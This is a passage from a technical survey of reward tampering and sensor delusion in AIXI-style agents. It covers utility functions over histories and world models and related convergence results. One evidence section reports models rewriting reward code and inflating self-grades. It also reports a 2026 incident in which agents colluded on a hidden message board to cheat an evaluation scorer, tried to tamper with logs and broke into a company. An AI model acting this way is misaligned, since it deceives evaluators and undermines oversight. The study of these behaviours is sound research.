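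The two sides also disagree about what people's behavior shows. Turner's side points out that people do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. Cohen answers that people are a poor model of a pure reinforcement learner because they have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that reinforcement learning did not produce. Evolution also did not make people pursue reproductive fitness for its own sake, which Cohen attributes to its slowness and its inability to test a policy on imagined cases. A training algorithm with a model of the world can run such tests, so it could simulate sperm banks, for example, which evolution has had no time to adapt people to.

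Cohen's video-game example shows that a very general agent must be *able* to pursue a score, but not that it will do so on tasks it already understands. He argues that an agent that has found this strategy useful in new settings would try it elsewhere and find that it works. That seems plausible if the agent continues to receive reward and learn from it, but it is less convincing for a system that developers train and then deploy without a reward signal.

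Turner has since moved some way toward Cohen's position and now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. One original reason for doubt was that an agent early in training has no concept of reward and so cannot come to seek it. Language models already have this concept before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking from the start.

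### Evidence from trained systems

Experiments so far partly support each side. In 2024, Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude on a series of tasks that they could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models altered that code in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials, which Turner counts as support for the original essay. In 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gave models much easier access to their reward by letting the grades they gave themselves determine it. The grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* tampered at a net loss of reward, which Cohen's argument does not explain because it assumes rational planning.

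The largest case is an incident from July 2026, not an experiment. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI for the evaluation organization METR, with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators found that the attack grew out of this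 work and seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked.

This is close to what Cohen and colleagues describe, in that the agents put considerable effort into finding out how their score was produced. Much of that effort went into challenges they could not solve honestly, which corresponds in the worked case to an $h$ near zero, where the test becomes worthwhile soonest. Turner's distinction still matters, because an agent may trick a scorer to pass a test without valuing the score itself, and the two motives can produce the same behavior. The agents also left enough traces for outsiders to reconstruct what they had done, whereas the agent in Cohen's argument would hide its tampering until nobody could stop it.

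## Giving the agent a utility function over its history

The smallest change a designer can make to AIXI is to replace the sum of rewards in its formula with another function of the history. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, called the resulting agent an observation-utility maximizer. In cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles, it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m} U(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

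The function $U$ assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts, and $\xi$ is the same universal mixture as before. The percepts no longer have to contain a reward. AIXI is the special case in which $U$ adds up the rewards in the history. Rewards from before cycle $k$ do not affect the choice, since they are the same for every action.

Heinisch proposed the same change in 2012 in *Universal agents and utility functions*, posted on the forum LessWrong. She considered a utility function strictly harder to provide than reward, because the designer has to know it ahead of time, but also strictly safer, because reward is one of the functions the designer could choose. The safety claim is true only of the best available function. A designer who writes a poor one may well create a more dangerous agent than a reward maximizer.

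One commenter on the post objected that the machine can use only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility. The chess player that holds a picture of a won game in front of its camera and Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent are examples of this problem. Because the history also contains the agent's actions, the designer can subtract utility for covering the lens. But then the agent will look for a way the designer did not anticipate to falsify the image.

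### Inferring the world from the history

Dewey replies to this objection that a well-made utility function can score a history by what all of it implies about events outside the agent, without treating every observation as accurate. It can give a low score to a history in which the agent tampered with its sensors.

One such function sets $U(h)$ to the probability the agent assigns, after the history $h$, to the real game having been won. If honest play wins with probability 0.6, and an agent that covers the lens neglects the game and wins with probability 0.05, then covering the lens is worth only 0.05, because the history includes the agent's action, and given that action the picture is no evidence about the board. Honest play is worth 0.6, because the average of the probabilities the agent may later hold equals the probability it holds now. So Dewey is right that a function of the history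 can, in principle, favor real wins over apparent ones.

The result depends on $U$ using the agent's own beliefs. The outcome is different if the designers write the inference themselves. Their function might return 0.95 after images that end in a win and 0.05 after images that end in a loss, unless the history contains an action from a list of known tricks. Honest play is now worth

$$0.6\cdot 0.95 + 0.4\cdot 0.05 = 0.59$$

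If the agent finds a trick that is missing from the list, such as persuading a visitor to hold up the picture, that plan is worth 0.95. The agent can predict that the real game will be lost, but its utility function does not use this prediction. To prevent this, the designers would have to draw inferences as well as the agent does in every history it could bring about. They cannot check those histories one by one, because even with two actions and two percepts there are $4^{20}$ histories of 20 cycles, or about a trillion.

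The designers could avoid this contest by relying on the agent's beliefs after all, but then they would have to define what counts as a won game inside an arbitrary program. Anyone who writes a utility function over models of the world faces the same problem. Dewey's reply therefore answers the objection about what $U$ can express, but leaves almost all the work of writing $U$ to the designers. It also assumes that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep the function it was given.

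### What a sum of rewards cannot express

A utility function over the history can also express goals that a sum of rewards cannot. Sutton conjectured that reward can express any goal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between finite histories and between lotteries over them.

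Four of their five conditions come from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness:* of any two lotteries, one is better or both are equally good.
- *Transitivity:* preferences never run in a circle.
- *Independence:* mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which of them is better.
- *Continuity:* if B is no better than A and no worse than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

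Preferences that satisfy these four are equivalent to maximizing the expected value of some utility function $u$ of the history. The fifth condition makes it possible to break $u$ down into rewards:

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is a single transition, made up of an observation and an action, and $t\cdot h$ is the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$. The empty history has utility 0. The discount $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may vary between transitions. The reward $r(t)$ is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the transition. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had earlier reached a similar result. Without an extra additivity condition, rewards alone may not be enough, and the agent also needs a signal that multiplies later rewards.

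A simple goal breaks the fifth condition. An agent acts twice, choosing L or R, with the same observation each time, and the goal is to make two different choices. A utility function over histories expresses this goal by giving 1 to LR and RL and 0 to LL and RR. For a Markov reward to express it, R must be worth more than L after the agent has chosen L, which requires $r(R) > r(L)$, and L must be worth more than R after the agent has chosen R, which requires $r(L) > r(R)$. No reward function satisfies both inequalities, whatever the discount.

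Neither a reward function nor $U$ can express a goal that breaks one of the other four conditions. For example, a taxi company might want the highest expected earnings among plans with an expected damage of at most 1. Plan A earns 5 and does no damage. Plan B earns 10 but does damage of 2, so the company prefers A. Suppose instead that a coin flip decides whether the company carries out its chosen plan or spends the day in the garage, which earns nothing and does no damage. With B, the expected damage is now exactly 1, which the company allows, and the expected earnings are 5, compared with 2.5 for A. The company now prefers the option with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function can encode only goals in which all outcomes are comparable and all values commensurable. Since $U$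 also reduces each history to one number, it has the same limitation.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to universal agents. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows any kind of environment but requires the reward to depend only on the latest transition. AIXI's reward arrives as part of the percept, and a principal who remembers the agent's first choice can give a reward of 1 when the second choice is different. Over a fixed lifetime without discounting, a principal can express any utility function by setting each cycle's reward to the resulting change in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. This requires a reward channel that can carry such amounts and that the agent does not tamper with.

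The fixed list of discount factors is a more serious restriction on AIXI. For example, a goal might make a win in cycle $n$ worth $1/n$ and a life without a win worth 0. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ and rewards between 0 and 1, all the rewards from cycle $n$ onwards add up to at most $2^{-(n-1)}$. For $n = 20$ that is about 0.000002, although the win should be worth 0.05. Scaling the goal down does not help, because $2^{-(n-1)}$ eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $1/n$. The discount $\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$ fits this goal exactly if the agent receives a reward of 1 in every cycle from the win onwards, but a designer who writes $U$ directly does not have to find such a list.

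### When no policy is best

Wyeth and Hutter describe *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* as apparently the first rigorous formulation of a general class of utility functions for AIXI. They allow histories of unlimited length, for which a well-defined utility function may still give the agent no best policy.

In their example, the agent can take action 0 or action 1 in each cycle. The first time it takes action 1, in cycle $t$, it receives a reward of $1 - 1/t$. All other rewards are 0, and there is no discounting. The reward for first taking action 1 is 0.5 in cycle 2, 0.9 in cycle 10 and 0.99 in cycle 100. Waiting one more cycle to take action 1 is always better than taking it now, but an agent that always waits receives no reward.

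To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require $U$ to be continuous, which is a different condition from the continuity of preferences above. $U$ is continuous if, as the agent's history grows, the highest and lowest utilities among its possible continuations approach the same number. The example fails this condition because, however long the agent has waited, some continuations are still worth almost 1, while waiting forever is worth 0. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is always continuous, because the rewards still to come eventually have almost no weight. Discounting the example by $2^{-t}$ gives the agent a best policy, which is to act in cycle 2 for a value of 0.125.

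The proof that continuity is sufficient starts, roughly, with a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. Since there are only finitely many actions, infinitely many of these policies agree on the first action. Of those, infinitely many agree on what to do after each possible first percept, and so on. This defines a limiting policy. If $U$ is continuous, the value of the limiting policy is the limit of the values, so it is a best policy. Continuity fails in the waiting example, where the policies "act in cycle $n$" have values approaching 1 but their limit, "never act", has value 0.

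Continuity excludes some reasonable goals along with the troublesome ones. A utility of 1 for never causing an accident, and 0 otherwise, is not continuous, because both values are still possible after any number of safe cycles. This goal still has a best policy, because the limit of a series of histories has at least as much utility as the histories in the series. A designer who needs a discontinuous function without a best policy could settle for a policy that comes close, such as acting in cycle 100, which is within 0.01 of the unattainable maximum.

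The condition also keeps expected utility well defined. As Heinisch noted, expected utility is always finite for an agent with a limited lifetime and finitely many percepts. Outside that case, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, found that an unbounded utility function can leave the expected utility of every policy undefined. An environment program that is ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight, but it may describe an outcome with far more than a thousand times the utility, so the sum over programs may not converge. Wyeth and Hutter's agents avoid this problem because a continuous function on histories is always bounded when the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite.

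### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Nobody can remove from the universal mixture the programs that stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can determine which programs will go on forever. A designer therefore has to deal with the semimeasure loss, which for hypothesis $\nu$ at a history $x$ is

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{y}\nu(xy)$$

where $y$ ranges over the possible next steps. If $U$ is defined only for infinite histories, it assigns no value to this missing probability.

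In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the loss as the agent's probability of dying, since an agent without a percept can take no further action. They proved that, for a reward-maximizing agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state where its reward is 0 forever.

This gives the number 0 a special status. If life brings an average reward of 0.6 per cycle, an agent that knows its environment tries to avoid death. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which ought to change nothing, reverses this preference because life now brings $-0.4$ per cycle and death still brings 0. Martin and colleagues showed that an agent with rewards between $-1$ and 0 will seek death.

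They also found that AIXI becomes increasingly confident of its survival, whatever the true danger. Each new percept counts against the hypotheses that had left some probability unassigned. If a hypothesis loses half its probability in every cycle, its weight relative to an otherwise identical hypothesis without loss falls by a factor of about a thousand in ten cycles. AIXI may still assign a high probability to dying if it takes an action it has not tried.

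Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss of probability tends to coincide with real danger to the agent. A program that stops may only be a model that makes no further predictions. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

### The worst case over compatible beliefs

Under this reading, a hypothesis with missing probability stands for a whole set of complete probability distributions. The set, called the core of $\nu$, contains every distribution $p$ that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. Whatever probability is missing after a history $x$ may go to any continuation of $x$. Wyeth and Hutter score a policy with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954 and that also works when probabilities do not add up. For a utility function that is bounded and never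 negative, it is

$$\oint U\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(U\ge b)\,db = \min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int U\,dp$$

The middle expression adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that utility is at least $b$. The expression on the right is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the core. An agent that maximizes this quantity therefore chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

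Suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to a win and 0.3 to a draw, with the remaining 0.2 missing. A win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The probability of getting at least a given utility is 0.8 for levels up to 0.5 and 0.5 for levels from there to 1, so the integral is $0.5\cdot 0.8 + 0.5\cdot 0.5 = 0.65$. This equals the expected utility if all the missing probability goes to a loss. Under the death reading, the designer has to pick a value $d$ for a game that breaks off, and the expected utility is $0.65 + 0.2d$. A third option is to rescale the given probabilities to add to 1, which gives about 0.81.

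For a discounted sum of rewards, the Choquet integral equals the usual value if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation is then all zeros, which adds nothing to the sum, just like death. The two readings differ when the lowest reward is not 0.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment in which the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 in each cycle and receives a reward equal to the action's number. But whenever it chooses 2, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before delivering the reward. The discount is $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$.

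An agent that always chooses 1 never faces a stop, so its value is $\sum_t 2^{-t} = 1$ under both readings. An agent that always chooses 2 has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of receiving the reward in cycle $t$. If stopping is death, its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t} = 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}4^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The safe action is better. Both actions have an expected reward of 1 in the first cycle, but the risky one may make the agent lose all its later rewards.

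If stopping is ignorance, the missing probability goes to the worst history that the possible rewards allow. The lowest reward is 1, so the agent can count on at least 1 in every cycle, and it receives 1 more in each cycle that the environment reaches:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t} + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = 1 + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

Wyeth and Hutter state only that this value is higher than the usual one, but the calculation shows that the agent's preferred action also changes, and it now takes the risk in every cycle.

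Subtracting 1 from both rewards shows which of the readings depends on where the reward scale starts:

| Reading of the loss | Rewards | Always the risky action | Always the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance | 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Death | 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Ignorance | 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The subtraction reverses the choice under the death reading, much as in the result of Martin and colleagues, but under the ignorance reading it lowers both values by 1 and leaves the choice unchanged. That is an advantage for a designer who has no reason to prefer one zero point over another.

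However, this supposedly pessimistic agent is not cautious about its own survival, because its worst case includes only continuations of the history and not the possibility that the history ends. If the environment's stopping means that someone has destroyed the machine, the agent accepts an even chance of destruction in every cycle because it assumes that rewards of at least 1 will keep coming. Only the death reading lets a designer make an early end worse than every continuation. Wyeth and Hutter note that Choquet integrals therefore cannot represent all the utility functions that the death reading allows.

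### How far the values can be computed

The ignorance reading also makes the agent's values somewhat easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter show that if $U$ is continuous and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below, including the value of the best policy. Such a program outputs rising lower bounds that converge on the true value, but nobody can tell how far the current bound is from that value.

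The death reading does not guarantee this. It requires the probability that the history ends at exactly $x$, which is the probability of $x$ minus the total probability of its continuations. A program can approximate both from below, but their difference may rise or fall as the approximations improve. With negative rewards, even the standard discounted value generally lacks the property.

The new result's practical gain is modest because Leike and Hutter needed only a weaker property for their approximations to AIXI, so it does not directly improve on their work. But the new result can help show that AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges to the right values, depending on the strength of the proof system.

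Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and that a principled way to redistribute the missing probability might be better. In a forum post, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls the work an early conference paper without complete proofs. He hopes to narrow down which utility functions are reasonable for agents like AIXI, but he does not think it is easy to write one that is both safe and useful, and he and Hutter do not attempt it in the paper.

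## Giving the agent a utility function over models of the world

A designer who scores histories has to work out what each history implies about the world. The agent's hypotheses already describe the world, including the parts the agent's sensors don't detect, so the designer can score those instead. This can be done by scoring every program in the universal mixture, or by selecting the most probable model and scoring only that.

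### Scoring every program

Alex Mennen proposed the first construction in 2012, and Wyeth and Hutter cite it as a forerunner of their own. A deterministic program, together with the agent's actions, determines everything that happens in the world it describes, and the agent's percepts are only part of that. Mennen's utility function $U$ therefore takes a program and a sequence of actions as its inputs. In cycle $k$ the agent takes the action

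$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $q(a_{1:m})$ is the percept sequence that $q$ outputs when given those actions. AIXI is again the special case in which $U$ adds up the rewards. Programs with the same output then get the same score, so AIXI's formula can leave the rewards outside the sum over programs. Mennen's function can give such programs different scores.

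Suppose a sealed room contains a lamp and the agent has a switch, but none of the agent's percepts depend on the lamp. The agent has two candidate models of the world. In a 10-bit program, the lamp is off and the switch turns it on. In a 12-bit program, the lamp is on and the switch turns it off. Utility is 1 if the lamp ends up lit and 0 otherwise. The shorter program has four times the weight, so using the switch has an expected utility of 0.8 and leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0.2. An agent that scored only its percepts would be indifferent between the two actions.

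The agent will never find out whether it chose correctly. When two programs predict different percepts, evidence can eventually outweigh their initial weights, but these two predict the same percepts, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 forever. The odds also depend on the programming language. In a language that made the second program shorter, the agent would leave the switch alone.

Mennen's agent makes no decision that a suitable function over histories could not also produce. The designer only has to average $U$ over the programs that fit the whole history:

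$$\bar U(a_{1:m}e_{1:m}) = \frac{\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a_{1:m})}{\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

This is the kind of function from the previous section that relies on the agent's own beliefs, so Wyeth and Hutter say that their framework subsumes the earlier proposals. In practice, the two versions differ in who does the inference. With Mennen's formula, the designer writes a rule for one program at a time, and a computer may be able to evaluate that rule by running the program. The averaged version requires sums over all the programs that fit, which no computer can compute exactly.

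The two versions also differ if the agent's lifetime is unlimited. Mennen's condition for a best policy to exist is that $U$ is bounded and, for each program separately, continuous in the agent's actions. A utility of 1 for winning a game that ends in cycle 50 meets this condition. The corresponding function over histories will usually fail Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition, because later percepts could always change the agent's beliefs about who won.

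For AIXI, it made little difference whether the mixture consisted of programs or of probability rules for percepts, but it matters when the utility function scores models of the world. If the designer wants the agent to value a lamp, a rule that only gives the probability of each percept contains no lamp to score. The designer also needs a $U$ that can find the lamp in any program, which is a separate problem. If the real world is too complex for any program in the mixture, the agent relies on programs that predict its percepts well but may be wrong about whatever the designer wanted it to value.

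### Scoring the most probable model

Hibbard arrived at his version by thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from his mental model that they were reasonably happy. A film on television would change what he saw but not his beliefs about the dogs. He concluded that an agent should likewise infer a model from its history and then compute utility from that model.

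Hibbard's models are stochastic programs, which can make random choices as they run. Given a history $h$, the agent selects the program that best combines a good fit with a short length:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q} P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q), \qquad \rho(q)=2^{-|q|}$$

$P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the agent's actions. By Bayes' theorem, the selected program is also the most probable one given the history. Call it $q_0$. Its internal states may include things the agent has not observed, so the agent averages over every sequence $z$ of internal states that could accompany the history:

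$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

For instance, if $q_0$ assigns probability 0.9 to the dogs being happy, a utility of 1 for happy dogs and 0 otherwise gives $u(h)=0.9$.

One stochastic program can replace many deterministic ones. To describe 100 coin flips, the universal mixture needs a program for each of the $2^{100}$ possible sequences, while a stochastic program can call a random number generator 100 times. Selecting one model also makes the utility function computable if the model has finitely many states and the procedure for finding the valued things in it always stops. Hibbard knows of no algorithm that finds the best model, but an agent can limit its search, for example to programs no longer than its history.

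The drawback is that the agent ignores every other model, however close its probability. Suppose it has given a patient a new medicine, and utility is 1 if the medicine works and 0 if it doesn't. The medicine fails in model A, which has probability 0.6, and works in model B, which has probability 0.4. The expected utility under the full mixture is 0.4, but the single-model agent uses only A and assigns the situation a value of 0.

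Suppose both agents can now run a laboratory test that is right 70 percent of the time. After a favorable result, the odds of B to A are $0.4\cdot0.7=0.28$ to $0.6\cdot0.3=0.18$, so B becomes the most probable model and the single-model agent's utility rises to 1. After an unfavorable result, A remains the most probable model. The single-model agent predicts with A, so it expects a favorable result with probability 0.3. Running the test therefore raises its expected utility from 0 to 0.3, although the test does nothing for the patient. The mixture agent's expected utility is 0.4 with or without the test, because Bayesian beliefs do not change on average.

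This calculation takes Hibbard's formula literally and selects a new model for each possible future history. A designer could instead have the agent score all its plans with the model it holds when it chooses. The agent would then have no motive to collect evidence for a model that gives higher utility. But it would plan as if A were certain, so it would also have no reason to run a test that might distinguish A from B. Hibbard gives the agent a separate reason to learn, which is a training goal that it follows at first and may return to from time to time.

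### Three hidden bits

Hibbard's first example shows why such an agent might leave a delusion box alone. The environment has three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change at each step by these rules:

$$s_t = r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1}\ \text{(flipped with probability 0.01)},\qquad r_t = s_{t-1},\qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. One of its actions turns on the box, which replaces $s$ and $v$ with any values the agent chooses. Another action, $a_t$, is a guess that affects nothing in the environment. Utility is 1 if $a_t = r_t$ and 0 otherwise.

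The agent does not know these rules at first, but it can infer that there is a hidden bit. When noise does not interfere, the two visible bits usually go through a seven-step cycle, even though two bits have only four possible states. The cycle also generally continues from the right step while the agent is using the box, so its state must be stored outside the agent's observations. Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. The designer has defined utility in terms of "the environment variable that is not observed", which refers to $r$ in the learned model.

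Since $r_t = s_{t-1}$, an agent that looked at $s$ in the previous step knows the hidden bit exactly and receives a utility of 1 every time. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the success rate as 0.99, but the noise affects only the rule for $s$, not the copying of $s$ into $r$.)

An agent in the box has to calculate the bits from the last values it saw, and it misses any flips that have happened since. Two flips that affect the same guess cancel out, so the guess is right whenever the number of relevant flips is even. With $n$ missed chances of a relevant flip, the probability of this is

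$$\frac{1+0.98^{\,n}}{2}$$

A flip disturbs $s$ in four of every seven steps, so only about four-sevenths of the missed chances matter for a particular guess.

| Consecutive steps in the box | Relevant chances of a flip, $n$ | Probability of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 87 | 50 | 0.68 |
| no limit | no limit | approaches 0.5 |

Even a single step in the box lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and the agent gains nothing from it because the displayed bits do not enter the utility function. If the designer had given a utility of 1 for matching the *displayed* value of $s$, the agent would have chosen the box. It could then display its own guess and be right every time, whereas honest prediction succeeds 99 percent of the time because the current value of $s$ is subject to noise.

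In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a bit that it can also observe. The environment draws this bit at random every four steps and keeps it constant in between. An agent that watches the bit predicts three of every four steps correctly and guesses the fourth, for an average of $0.75+0.25\cdot0.5=0.875$. An agent that stays in the box averages 0.5. But the agent only has to look once after each draw, so it would lose nothing by using the box for the other three steps. The example therefore shows that the agent will not stay in the box all the time, but it doesn't rule out that the agent will sometimes use it.

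Hibbard says he is arguing from examples and has not proved that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He adds that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model has no reason to keep observing, because it can calculate everything. The delusion box would then neither raise nor lower its utility, so a small convenience could lead the agent to choose it. Hibbard replies that our universe is stochastic and no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. Even so, his argument gives the agent no reason to keep observing things that don't affect its utility.

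The argument also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard considers accuracy a more basic requirement than avoiding delusion. In his example, someone who models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Like a knowledge-seeking agent, an agent with a utility function over its world model may also seek more sensors.

### Utility that ignores the sensor

The examples rely on the value of future information. Everitt and Hutter give a shorter argument for an agent that acts only once. They split each state of the world $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, such as the position on the chessboard, and a delusion function $d_s$, which describes what the agent's sensor does to the incoming signal. A utility function is *inner-state-based* if it assigns the same utility to all states with the same $\check s$, regardless of $d_s$.

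Let $B(s\mid a)$ be the agent's probability of reaching state $s$ by taking action $a$. The expected utility of $a$ is then

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check s} u(\check s)\Big[\sum_{d_s} B(\check s,d_s\mid a)\Big]$$

The bracket adds up the probabilities of all sensor conditions that go with the same inner state, which gives the probability of that inner state. The value therefore no longer depends on the sensor's condition, so the agent has no direct motive to alter the sensor.

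Suppose the agent wins with probability 0.6 if it plays honestly and 0.55 if it wastes a move altering the sensor. If its utility function is based on the inner state and assigns 1 to a win and 0 otherwise, the two plans have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.55, so the agent plays honestly.

A function can depend on the state of the world and still recommend tampering. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is

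$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s)=d_s(u'(s))$$

where $u'$ is the reward before it passes through the sensor. This function scores the state of the world, but the part it scores is the reward that comes out of the sensor. Fixing that output at 1 makes the altered sensor worth 1, against 0.6 for honest play. Mennen's formula allows the same mistake, since $U$ can read the percepts that a program outputs. Scoring a model instead of a history is therefore not enough. The function must also ignore the part of the model that represents the agent's own inputs.

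A utility function that almost ignores the sensor is nearly as good as one that ignores it entirely. If changing the sensor never changes the utility of a state by more than $\varepsilon$, each plan's value is within $\varepsilon$ of what it would be with an intact sensor. The agent would then give up at most $2\varepsilon$ of real utility to tamper. Everitt and Hutter suggest adding up utility over many small pieces of the state description. This assumes that the principal cares about all parts of the world roughly equally and that the sensor occupies only a small part of the description. If utility is the average score of 1,000 pieces, each between 0 and 1, and the sensor affects two of them, $\varepsilon$ is 0.002.

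The theorem removes the motive for tampering but doesn't give the agent a reason to protect its sensor, as Hibbard's first example does. The theorem also leaves the designer to separate the sensor from the rest of the world inside the agent's model. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his model-based functions are different in spirit from theirs, though Everitt and Hutter think a similar argument applies to both. They call the tampering in their theorem *direct* to distinguish it from a value learner's attempts to shift the evidence about its goal.

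### When expected utility does not converge

All these constructions assume that the expected utilities exist, which can fail when utility is unbounded. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an agent that makes a single choice. The environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent knows its output for finitely many inputs and considers trying a new input $k$, whose expected utility is

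$$\sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

Expected utility is a sum over all functions the agent considers possible. These include every computable function that fits the known outputs, and the probabilities of the computable functions must stay above some positive, computable lower bound. De Blanc showed that, under these conditions, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

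The proof uses a function $B$ that no computable function stays above from some point on. With all programs numbered, $B(x)$ is the largest output on input $k$ among the programs up to number $x$ that produce one. (The Busy Beaver numbers have the same growth property.) A program that produces one of these record outputs can be used to build a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and, for any new input, gives an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the record.

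The construction is mechanical, so some computable function limits how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink. The records outgrow that limit infinitely often, so infinitely many terms of the sum have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum cannot converge.

de Blanc extended the result in 2009 to an agent that interacts with its environment again and again. If a program can find percept sequences that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the same holds for arbitrarily low utility as well, it is always undefined. More experience does not help, because the environments in the proof reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. Ruling out other environments only makes these more probable.

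The 2009 theorem covers only utility functions that depend on percepts. De Blanc considers this perhaps his most questionable assumption and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. A utility function over models falls outside the theorem, but the same construction seems to apply to Mennen's formula if $U$ counts something without limit, such as happy people, because a short program can describe a world with an enormous number of them. Mennen avoids the problem by assuming that $U$ is bounded. Hibbard's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and because he uses a single finite model, he only has to compute a finite sum.

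De Blanc lists four possible remedies. One is to let utility depend on something other than percepts, although convergence must then be checked for each function. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence (the length of the shortest program that produces it). This complexity is unbounded, but its expected value is finite under the rapidly shrinking prior he uses as an illustration. It would not help AIXI, because the expected complexity is infinite when each program $q$ has AIXI's weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

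The designer could also exclude some computable environments, at the risk of excluding the real one. De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest approach. A bounded function guarantees convergence, but beyond some point, more of a good thing adds almost no utility. If $n$ happy people are worth $n/(n+10^6)$, one billion are worth about 0.9990 and ten billion about 0.9999. The agent would then choose a certain billion over a 99.9 percent chance of ten billion.

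## Finding what is valued inside a learned model

Hibbard's agent could find its hidden bit because its model contained only one variable the agent did not see. A learned model of the real world has no labels on the things a designer cares about, and two models that predict equally well may store the same thing in different forms.

### Two programs for one tank

An agent controls a pump that fills or drains a tank by one unit of water per stroke, and it reads the level from a gauge that runs from 0 to 10. The designers want the tank full. Program A, which is 20 bits long, stores the water level and sends it to the gauge. Program B, which is 22 bits long, stores the empty space above the water and subtracts it from 10 to get the reading. Both programs predict the same readings whatever the agent does, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favor of A, as they did for the hidden lamp in the previous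 section.

Suppose the designers examined A and defined utility as the number that the program stores.

| Plan | Utility in A | Utility in B | Expected utility at 4 to 1 for A | Expected utility at 4 to 1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Drain the tank | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

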